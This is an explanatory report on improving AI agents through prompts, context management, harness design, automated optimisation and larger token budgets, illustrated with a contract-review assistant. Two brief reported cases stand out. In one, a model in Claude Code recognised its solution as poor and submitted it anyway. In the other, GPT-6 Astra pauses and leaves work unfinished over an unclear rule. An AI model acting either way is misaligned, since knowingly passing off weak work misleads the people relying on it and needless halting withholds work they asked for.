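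Asking the model to reason therefore helped only a little, even though reasoning itself helped a great deal, because the model mostly reasoned without being asked. The smaller figure is usually the relevant one for a product team, whose realistic alternative is a prompt that just asks for the answer. The instruction matters even less for the latest models from the leading developers, which reason by default and often don't let users turn reasoning off.

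Direct tests on reasoning models are older but consistent with this. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a June 2025 report from the Wharton School, Meincke and colleagues found that such models gained little from being told to think step by step and took 20–80% longer to answer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a drop in accuracy of up to 36.3% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, but the comparison was with a different model, GPT-4o, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

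Ariel and colleagues also found that examples can lower accuracy. Showing models five school mathematics questions with answers but no working before the real question lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average, compared with simply asking for the answer. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models had apparently copied the format of the examples and stopped working the problems out. When the researchers cut answers short in both conditions to prevent reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

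If the contract team includes sample findings in its prompt, each should show how the lawyer got from the wording of the clause to the conclusion. A list of clause numbers marked "problem" or "no problem" might teach the assistant to answer without checking the wording.

Another common technique is to assign the model a persona, such as an expert contracts lawyer. In *Playing Pretend*, another Wharton report from 2025, Basil and colleagues tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas made no significant difference to accuracy for five of the six. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to current models, still recommends giving the model a role to focus its behaviour and tone. The two are consistent, since a persona could change how a report reads without making it more accurate. The team can use a persona if clients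 like the style, but shouldn't expect it to help the model find more liability caps.

### How much context to supply

The contract assistant failed eight times because it had too little information. But models tend to use information less reliably as the context grows, an effect often called context rot. Giving the assistant everything that might be relevant could therefore make it less reliable, even if it all fits within the million tokens that some models accept.

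Anthropic attributes this partly to the way a language model relates every token in its context to every other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so a 40,000-token contract gives 1.6 billion pairs, and adding four more contracts of the same length gives 40 billion. Training data also contains fewer very long texts than short ones. Anthropic describes the result as a gradual decline that is gentler in some models than in others, but gives no figures.

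*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., October 2025) tested five models on problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, with irrelevant material added to lengthen the input. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly and the input was well within their stated limits. It also fell when the filler was mostly blank space. The models are now more than a year old and newer ones may cope better, but the experiment shows that a model can find the right passage and still use it poorly.

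The contract team can measure the effect on its own product by running the assistant on 20 tuning contracts, first with only the documents each one needs and then with ten unrelated agreements added. If the second score is much lower, the product should select documents more strictly. If the scores are about the same, the team can include documents that may not be relevant, which is the safer error when a missing document would make the review fail.

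If the relevant material is too long, the team can reduce it in several ways. The product can delete the raw results of old searches once the model has used them. It can also summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and it risks losing a detail that matters later. The product can also have separate copies of the model read different documents. According to Anthropic, each copy may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If 20 copies each read one earlier agreement and return 1,500 tokens, the main model receives 30,000 tokens instead of 800,000.

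For inputs over about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends putting the documents first and the instructions and question after them. It also suggests having the model quote the relevant passages before it starts the task, which helps it ignore the rest.

### Automated prompt optimisation

Someone on the contract team could spend weeks reading failed reviews and adjusting the prompt. Software can do much of the same work by having one model revise the instructions for another. A widely used method is GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the contract assistant, it would run roughly as follows:

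1. The team divides its 50 tuning contracts into 35 for finding faults and 15 for scoring, and supplies its present prompt as the first candidate.
2. The software picks a candidate and runs it on a few of the 35 contracts, keeping the full transcripts and the scorer's comments.
3. A model reads these and works out in words what went wrong, for example that the assistant never opened the schedules.
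4. The model writes a revised prompt to correct the fault.
5. The software tries the revision on the same few contracts. If it does better than its parent there, the software scores it on all 15 scoring contracts and adds it to the pool.
6. The software repeats the process from step 2 until it has used up its budget, then returns the candidate with the best score.

GEPA keeps as a candidate for revision any prompt that is among the best on at least one contract, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose prompt A passes 13 of the 15 contracts and prompt B passes only 11, but B passes the two that A fails. A simpler method that always revised the prompt with the best overall score would discard B, while GEPA can keep both and combine their strengths.

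Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding good results. GEPA scored up to 20% higher and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA may help less with a stronger model that already handles vague instructions well.

The main risk is overfitting, which is worse than with manual tuning because the search tries so many prompts. Suppose the software scores 50 candidates on the 15 contracts, and each candidate is no better than the original prompt, with an 80% chance of passing each contract. If all the results were independent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one candidate passed all 15 by luck. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult contracts, which makes a lucky perfect score less likely but still possible.

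A final test on unused contracts is therefore even more important here. The team has already run its 20 held-back contracts once, so new ones would be better. The team should also read the winning prompt. A rule such as "check Schedule 4 for the cap" is an obvious sign of overfitting, and a prompt that has gained a new rule after every failure may contain contradictions like those Anthropic removed from Claude Code.

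Testing 50 candidate prompts on 15 contracts of 40,000 tokens each takes 30 million tokens, even if the assistant reads each contract only once per prompt. That may be cheap compared with a lawyer's time, but the resulting prompt is tuned to one model, and the team may have to pay for the search again when it changes models. Some newer methods search over the whole harness rather than just the prompt.

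### What current guides recommend

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish prompting guides for individual models, and both now recommend less prescriptive prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommended explicit limits on the scope and length of the work. Its later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and leave the method to the model. A companion page advises cutting most step-by-step guidance unless the product requires that exact process. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. It adds that one short instruction now works as well as a list of every behaviour to avoid.

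Both companies also recommend telling the model when to stop and ask. Anthropic suggests that Fable 5 pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, a real change in the scope of the task, or information that only the user has. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives almost the same list. Its sample instructions on finishing a task run to several paragraphs, so even "shorter" instructions may need more than a few words. Conflicting instructions have also become more of a problem in some respects. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors but is more sensitive to its context, so an unclear rule in a skill can make it pause and leave work unfinished.

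Anthropic's advice on examples is not entirely consistent. It calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones improve accuracy. But its July article on Claude Code says that examples of tool use limit the newest models. Both could be true, since examples help when the team wants every report to look the same and hurt when the model should look for a better approach. Neither document gives figures that would settle the question.

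A prompt that works well on one model can make another perform worse, even if the second is more capable. Claude Opus 5 tends to write too much, so Anthropic recommends asking it to be concise. GPT-6.2 Astra is already concise, and OpenAI tells developers to reconsider any instruction to be concise left over from an earlier model. Most Claude models benefit from a reminder to check their work, but Opus 5 checks without one and wastes time if the reminder stays in.

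### One prompt for two models

For an older model, such as GPT-5.2, the contract team might write:

> You are an expert commercial lawyer acting for the buyer. Review the supply agreement above. Follow these steps in order:
>
> 1. List every defined term.
> 2. Fetch every other document that the agreement incorporates.
> 3. Compare each clause with the client's list of unacceptable terms.
> 4. For each problem, give the clause number, quote the relevant words and explain the risk in no more than 60 words.
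> 5. Check every clause number against the agreement.
>
> Review ALL clauses. Do NOT stop to ask whether you should continue. Do NOT report a clause just because it is unusual.
>
> Example: "Clause 14.2: 'all losses arising from delay'. The clause sets no limit, and clause 15 exempts it from the general cap. The client requires a cap on all liability."

For a newer one, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, it might write:

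> Review the supply agreement above for our client, the buyer. The client's lawyers will use your report to decide what to renegotiate. A missed problem could cost the client a great deal, and false alarms waste the lawyers' time. Report every clause that conflicts with the client's list of unacceptable terms, and explain why. Treat any document that the agreement incorporates as part of it. Finish the whole review before you reply. If you cannot obtain a document, complete the rest and say which conclusions depend on it.

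The second version leaves out the persona and the order of work. Instead of using capitals and prohibitions, it explains who will use the report and the consequences of each kind of mistake, so the model can judge doubtful clauses itself. The clause number and quotation are now required fields in the reporting tool. The second version also omits the example, though the team might restore it if reports start to vary in style.

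Both versions include the instructions about incorporated documents and finishing the review because they address 11 of the failures in the first test. The newer model may be better at finding a master agreement, but the team has no reason to rely on that.

Before adopting either version, the team should run both prompts on both models using the tuning contracts, because the longer prompt might still do better on the newer model. A shorter prompt would save very little, since either one is a few hundred tokens at most and the contract is 40,000. The team should therefore keep whichever prompt finds more of the problems with fewer false alarms.

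## Choosing tools and a harness

The contract team's new instructions tell the assistant to treat every incorporated document as part of the agreement. To follow them, the assistant needs a tool that fetches those documents and a harness that lets it use the tool when it finds a reference to one. The team can write its own harness, adapt an open-source one, or build on a finished product such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

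### Three designs on one contract

Suppose a client asks whether its liability for a data breach is capped. The supply agreement caps liability "as set out in the Master Agreement". The master agreement sets a cap but exempts "Security Incidents", a term that a separate security policy defines. The assistant can search a document and fetch another.

The simplest design is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. It is the basic agent loop:

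1. The model reads the question and asks for a search on "liability".
2. The harness runs the search and adds the clause it finds to the context.
3. The model sees the reference to the master agreement and asks for that document.
4. The harness fetches it, the model notices the undefined term, and the model asks for the security policy.
5. When the model writes an answer instead of another request, the loop ends.

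The model makes each decision after seeing the latest result, so it can follow an unexpected reference. But the loop doesn't force it to check its work. If it stops after step 3 and reports that the cap applies, the client gets a wrong answer.

In a plan-then-execute harness, the model first writes a plan without using any tools: find the liability clause, fetch any document it refers to, list the exceptions, answer. The model then carries out the plan with the tools, in a fresh context that includes the plan. Having the plan makes the model less likely to forget the exceptions. But the model wrote the plan before seeing the master agreement, so it has no step for the security policy.

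The third design separates planning, acting and rating. A planner divides the task into parts, an actor does one part at a time with the tools, and a rater reads the result and accepts it or sends it back. If the actor reports a cap without opening the security policy, the rater can send the result back because "Security Incidents" is undefined. All three can be the same model with different instructions, in which case the rater may miss the same errors as the actor.

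METR's Triframe harness applies a similar idea to every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. With three actors and two raters, each action would take six model calls, compared with one in ReAct.

The commercial products have fairly ordinary designs. According to METR, Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search files or plan the next steps. Each subagent is a separate run of a model with its own context. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's own harnesses.

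### Three comparisons that seem to disagree

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested all three designs on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used five models and 139 questions, 53 easier and 86 harder, with three attempts at each. The largest gap between designs was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

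That 28-point gap leaves out the runs that hit a software fault. For some web pages, Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software could not read, and the request failed. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The fault mostly hit the two planning harnesses, so 14 is probably too low. But the excluded runs had all run into trouble fetching a page, so they were not a random sample, and 28 may be too high.

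The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, whereas the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning harnesses had nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus. Either the better tools or the shared planning step could therefore explain the gap.

Only the comparison between the two planning harnesses isolates the effect of the harness's design. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with plan-then-execute. On the harder questions, it scored 86% with that design and 75% with the planner, actor and rater, although the margins of error overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, did worst with plan-then-execute, scoring 23% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its score with its best harness.

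Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, to keep costs predictable. A model that reasons before acting can do some of its own planning, so a separate planning step might help less in a product that leaves reasoning on.

In February 2026, METR tested whether its time horizons would have been longer if it had used Claude Code and Codex instead of its own harnesses. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To allow for chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated both horizons. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, so it and ReAct were about even. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

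METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The transcripts suggest that the lack of a user in METR's tests was a handicap, since people normally check on these products as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply, and in one run Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR also did not test the GPT-5-Codex model, which may suit Codex better than plain GPT-5 does.

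The third comparison found the largest differences. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks. The leaderboard usually runs each model both in a general-purpose harness, where the model takes every action by writing Python code, and in a harness designed for the benchmark. At best, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues say the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress.

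All of these differences are relative to one general-purpose harness, and they would have been even larger with a worse baseline. Most of the specialised harnesses raised accuracy, but some did so only by using many more tokens. Some specialised harnesses may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

| Comparison | What it compared | Measure | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | A standard ReAct harness and two planning designs, with partly different tools | Accuracy on general-assistant questions | 28 points, or 14 with faulty runs counted as wrong |
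| METR | Two commercial products and METR's own harnesses | Time horizon, mainly on software tasks | None that was significant |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Specialised harnesses and one general-purpose harness | Cost at equal accuracy | About 100 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared well-developed harnesses and gave each model the METR harness that seemed to suit it better. The other two comparisons include a general or default harness that nobody had adapted to the task. Replacing a poor harness with a decent one can matter a great deal, even though switching between decent ones may change little. The comparisons also use different measures, and METR's horizons would not show it if two harnesses reached the same accuracy at very different costs.

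A more recent test of programming agents also found little difference between competent harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses, including Claude Code and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. Each harness was best for two of the models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. On the larger task set, scores were within 5 points of each other in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, any lead for Claude Code was small.

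For the contract team, this suggests starting with a simple loop and good tools, then testing one alternative on the same 50 contracts. Starace recommends that evaluators also test at least one alternative harness, because this reveals when a score depends heavily on the harness. The choice also affects cost. In the GAIA study, a correct answer to a harder question cost between $0.23 and $1.20, depending on the model and harness.

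### Which parts make the difference

Testing whole harnesses doesn't show which of their parts are useful. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and adds one part at a time. It uses the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent can run an existing program and has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves the same way.

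| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 points | +3.54 points |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The file tools only let the model do things it could already do from the command line, so the gain apparently came from presenting those actions more clearly.

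Subagents helped only when they had a job specific to the task, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's. Subagents with general roles, such as requirements analysis and architecture design, lowered both models' scores. The contract team would probably gain more from a subagent that checks every cross-reference than from a general "legal researcher".

Compression cut the tokens sent to the model by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, but it also removed details that the agent needed later. The full harness included compression and still did best overall. A version with everything except compression and the general subagents might have done better, but Hu and colleagues did not report one.

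The transcripts also show that more activity is not always better. While copying a program called jq, the agent in the bare harness ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. But with another program, calcurse, the agent in the bare harness looked at the original only three times before it started writing, and scored 62%. In the full harness, it looked 45 times and scored 75%.

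Instructions sometimes work best as code. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared a general agent built on Codex with one specialised for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The general agent already had a description that explained when to reset a game. Rodionov told it not to reset the game and had a short script reset it at each "game over". This closed 34–60% of the gap between the two agents, although it gave the general agent no new information.

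The contract team could do the same with incorporated documents. Software can look for phrases such as "as set out in the Master Agreement" and fetch the documents they name before the model starts. The model then only has to find the references the software missed.

An earlier, even smaller change in Rodionov's study added an instruction for the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The harness then reminded the agent of the goal and let it continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and reasoning setting. The agent also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

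### Do stronger models need less harness?

In the GAIA study, the choice of harness mattered less for stronger models on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. Starace had registered a prediction before running the study that the harness would matter less as models improve. Many developers expect the same, because a capable model can plan and check its own work. With the faulty runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, which made Opus the most sensitive to the harness, though the same doubts about tools and excluded runs apply to this result.

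In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) found the opposite pattern. They had strong models write harnesses for weaker ones, then tested the weaker models with those harnesses on questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. In a typical question, someone leaves a room before an object is moved, and the model must say where that person will look for it. The model writing the harness could see 5% of the questions with their answers, and the final test had 3,900 questions.

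Five models each wrote harnesses for the same two target models. The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 75%, and raised the average for Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger target, from 76% to 87%. Each target ran four benchmarks with each of the five writers' harnesses, for 20 cases per target. GPT-5.4-mini never fell below its original score, but Gemini did in nine cases. Gemini already answered 98% of one benchmark correctly, so a harness could barely raise that score but could easily lower it.

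However, the weaker model had more room to improve. Its harnesses removed about half of its errors (26 of 51 points), and the stronger model's removed nearly as large a share (11 of 24). Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the gain in each case and the room left for improvement.

This partly explains the GAIA result. With ReAct, Opus got 83% of the easier questions right but only 56% of the harder ones, so a better harness had far more errors to correct on the harder questions. A strong model may need little help with work it already does well but still gain from a harness on harder work.

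To gain from a harness, a model needs both room to improve and the ability to use what the harness offers. Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs a reported fault in existing software, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. On the repair tasks, the DeepSeek models showed both limits. OpenCode barely helped the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

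In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) used a harness to improve a small and very weak model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks in simulated everyday apps. The model acted as summariser, agent and corrector in turn, and its success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from about 9 to 15 of the 168 tasks. That is a large relative gain, but the model still failed about nine times in ten, which is too often for a product anyone could sell.

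Many of the harnesses in the study by Qian and colleagues answered questions in ordinary code without consulting the target model, so they replaced the model for those questions rather than helping it. One scored 88% with code and rules answering every question. This works when the questions follow a pattern, and the code did least on the benchmark with free-form dialogue. Contracts fall somewhere in between. Code can check whether every defined term has a definition, but a person or a model still has to judge what an indemnity means.

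### Why a harness helps, and what a model can absorb

It is odd that such simple procedures help models that can already do advanced mathematics. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, October 2026) offers an explanation from the theory of computation. A model may be able to perform each step of a procedure but not the whole procedure in one go.

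The contract team's documents provide a good illustration. Draw an arrow from one document to another whenever the first incorporates the second. The supply agreement ultimately incorporates the security policy if a path of arrows leads from one to the other. Checking one arrow is easy, since it only requires looking at one document. A harness can find the path by repeating that easy step:

1. Put the supply agreement on a list of documents to examine.
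2. Take the oldest document on the list and ask the model which others it incorporates.
3. Add any document that has not been on the list before.
4. Answer "yes" when the security policy appears, or "no" when the list is empty.

This is a breadth-first search. If each question to the model covers one possible arrow, N documents require at most N² questions, or 900 for 30 documents. The harness only has to track which documents have been found and which still need to be examined.

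Now suppose a model without a harness receives the whole map of arrows and must say whether a path exists. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Gai and colleagues argue that no such model can answer correctly for every map, however large:

- Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can reproduce anything that a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass. Theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.
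- A short chain of thought doesn't change this. If the input has length n, the model writes c·log₂ n tokens and each token has k possible values, there are k^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ k) possible chains. That number grows only as a power of n, so a circuit can check all the chains side by side with two extra layers.
- Finding a path is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it may guess and check. A TC⁰ circuit that always found the path could be adapted to solve every problem in NL.
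- Most theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the model without a harness must fail on some maps.

The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited size and to the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail on five contracts. It also covers only short chains of thought, and a model that reasons at length could write out the search itself.

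Gai and colleagues then tested whether training could give a model the benefit of a harness. They recorded a model working in a harness and trained a student model to imitate the recordings without one. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, students the same size as the original model performed worse than the original did with its harness, regardless of the training data or number of training steps. Larger students matched it and eventually did better. A very simple harness, which deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again, was easier to imitate, even for students of the same size. On arithmetic problems, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap.

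A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on competition mathematics. The harness had it write 64 solutions and merge them four at a time until one was left, which took 85 calls. Accuracy was 43.6% with the harness, about 31% for the model alone, and about 36% for the best student models of the same size. A 4-billion-parameter student trained in the same way matched the harness.

Later models are often larger or reason for longer, so they may themselves do the searching, comparing and backtracking that a harness supplies today. Whether to build those parts anyway depends on timing. But a tool that fetches documents will still be necessary, because training cannot teach a model the contents of a client's private security policy.

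### Automated harness search

A harness is a program, so a programming agent can write and improve it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a system that does so in a loop:

1. The system runs a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks. It saves each one's code, scores and complete transcripts in a folder.
2. A programming agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in their experiments, looks through the folder for the causes of failures and writes one or more new harnesses.
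3. The system checks that each new harness runs, tests it on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the harnesses that no other beats on both accuracy and token use, and tests them on tasks held back from the search.

A typical Meta-Harness search tried about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and took a few hours. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA revise wording using limited feedback, whereas Meta-Harness can change how the harness searches, what it stores and when it calls the model. Its agent can also read the full record of earlier rounds. In the most demanding experiment, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round.

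The full transcripts were essential. On a text-classification problem, Lee and colleagues compared the complete system with one that gave the agent only code and scores. The typical harness the agent produced scored 50.0% with transcripts and 34.6% without them. Replacing the transcripts with summaries raised the score only to 34.9%.

They tested the method in three areas:

| Task | Best harness found | Comparison |
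|---|---|---|
| Classifying legal, medical and chemical texts | 48.6% | 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness |
| 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, average of five models | 38.8% | 34.1% without retrieved examples, 37.5% with a standard keyword search |
| TerminalBench-2 command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-designed harness that the search started from |

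The classification result is the most convincing. The winning harness used less than a quarter of the context of its closest hand-designed rival, and it also had the best average on nine datasets that were not used in the search. In mathematics, the harness improved all five models, four of which the search had never used. But the keyword search produced most of that gain and scored only 1.3 points lower.

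The TerminalBench-2 result is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues searched for a harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks. They checked for harness code that named particular tasks, but that wouldn't catch subtler overfitting. The 1.7-point lead also amounts to only one or two tasks. On the same leaderboard, Opus 4.6 scored only 58.0% in Claude Code. Several teams tune harnesses for this benchmark, which may be why Claude Code trails by so much here when it was competitive in METR's test.

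A higher score can mean that the model solves new tasks, or that it more often solves tasks it could already solve sometimes. To tell the two apart, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used Meta-Harness on smaller models and ran each task many times. One test asked GPT-OSS-20B to predict criminal charges from descriptions of 100 cases. The new harness raised its average success rate by 25 points. Over 64 attempts at each case, the model solved 53 cases at least once with the old harness and 56 with the new one, gaining seven and losing four. About 21 of the 25 points came from cases that the model could already solve some of the time.

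That is still valuable to a lawyer who will see only one report, but it limits what a team can expect from harness tuning on its hardest tasks. On hard questions that required combining several articles, a small model solved 71–73% at least once in 128 attempts with its new harnesses and 71% with the old one. A model four times larger solved 78% with the old harness.

The exceptions came mostly from better access to information. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the old harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. In the contract team's first test, the eight reviews without a master agreement failed because of a similar lack of information.

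If the team tried 60 harnesses on its 50 tuning contracts, it would pay for 3,000 reviews plus the programming agent's work. As with an optimised prompt, it might have to repeat some of the work after changing models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well different models improve harnesses, found that the improvements carried over only partly to models that the search had not used.

### Training a model together with its harness

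A company that develops both a model and a harness can adjust each to suit the other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while changing Claude Code to exploit Claude's strengths. Competitors would not easily be able to copy the result, and an outside developer might find that a new Claude model worked worse in the developer's harness. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark in their data, but that doesn't establish the cause.

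Several papers describe ways to do such joint training. In each round, *VACE* (2026) trains the model in the current harness, uses the transcripts to propose a revised harness, and then tests the newly trained model in both on a separate set of tasks. It keeps the revised harness for the next round only if the model performs better in it. *Co-Harness* (2026) also alternates between the model and the harness, improving one while holding the other fixed.

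The argument for changing both is that a fixed harness limits what the model can learn. *HarnessX* (2026) points out that a model can't practice an ability if the harness never supplies the tools or information that call for it. For example, a contract model trained without a way to fetch documents would never learn when to fetch one.

Joint training could also tie a model too closely to one harness. *CoHARL* (2026) trains a single model in a pool of different harnesses, which might reduce that risk.

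Evidence is mixed on how much today's commercial models depend on their makers' harnesses. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks in Claude Code but only 70% in Codex. But GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, an independent harness, rather than in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, varied by less than one point across all four harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Opus 5.5 had at most a small lead in Claude Code, which suggests that a simple independent harness can suit a Claude model about as well.

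The contract team cannot retrain Claude or GPT, but it can test the model developer's own harness along with the alternatives. If that harness does much better on the tuning contracts, the team can build on it, or look for the tool formats and instructions that explain the difference and copy those.

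## Running longer, trying repeatedly and fine-tuning

With a harness in place, the contract team can still get more from the same model by having it do more work on each contract. If the model has downloadable weights, the team can also train it further on its own examples. Either method costs money and may not help.

### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to get more from today's models is to let the agent run longer. The agent resends its context at every step, so a 30-step review of a 40,000-token agreement uses at least 1.2 million tokens. A limit of 1 million tokens would stop the review around step 25.

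A long run eventually fills the context, and compaction then lets it continue from a summary. The harness can also allow resubmission by prompting the model, after it answers, to improve the answer or try a different approach.

Longer runs, compaction and resubmission are all forms of what researchers call serial scaling, which means extending a single run. In parallel scaling, the product starts several separate runs on the same contract, then picks one result or combines them. A mistake in one run doesn't affect the others, but the model also can't use what went wrong in one run to improve another.

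### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these methods add. The researchers, mostly at AISI, tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six models ran in the same simple ReAct harness, which summarised the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 answers per run.

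Each model did ten runs of every task. In five of them, the harness reported after each answer whether it was correct (or, for medical questions, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the harness reported only that the answer had been saved. The study also reused earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted one and five had attempted the other, always with feedback.

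| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | AISI's token limit | Average gain beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
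| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | 1, in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are tiny because the table counts only what models gained beyond the most generous limit in common use, which is already high for software. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, without specifying whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. Most of the improvement must therefore come between 1 million tokens and the limit where the table starts counting. A team that stops its programming agent at 1 million tokens probably has a lot to gain from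 a larger budget, while a team already at 10 million has little.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and an agent can't check a medical answer that way. McFadyen and colleagues say their harness may also have suited the task badly, or the model scoring the answers may have been too unreliable to detect improvement. Contract review falls in between, because the assistant can check whether it has followed every cross-reference but not whether it has understood an indemnity. The team can find out how much a higher token limit helps by running the assistant on its tuning contracts with limits of 1, 3 and 10 million tokens.

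The cybersecurity results show the steadiest gains. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI with the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

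The rise is smooth overall but more abrupt on individual tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that successful runs at a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so each increase in the budget makes another group of tasks solvable. They could use their method to distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, which takes much less compute than running everything to 50 million. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

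### Time horizons at different budgets

Tasks that take people longer usually need more tokens. AISI compared human completion time with token use on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, counting the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though this varies a lot. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

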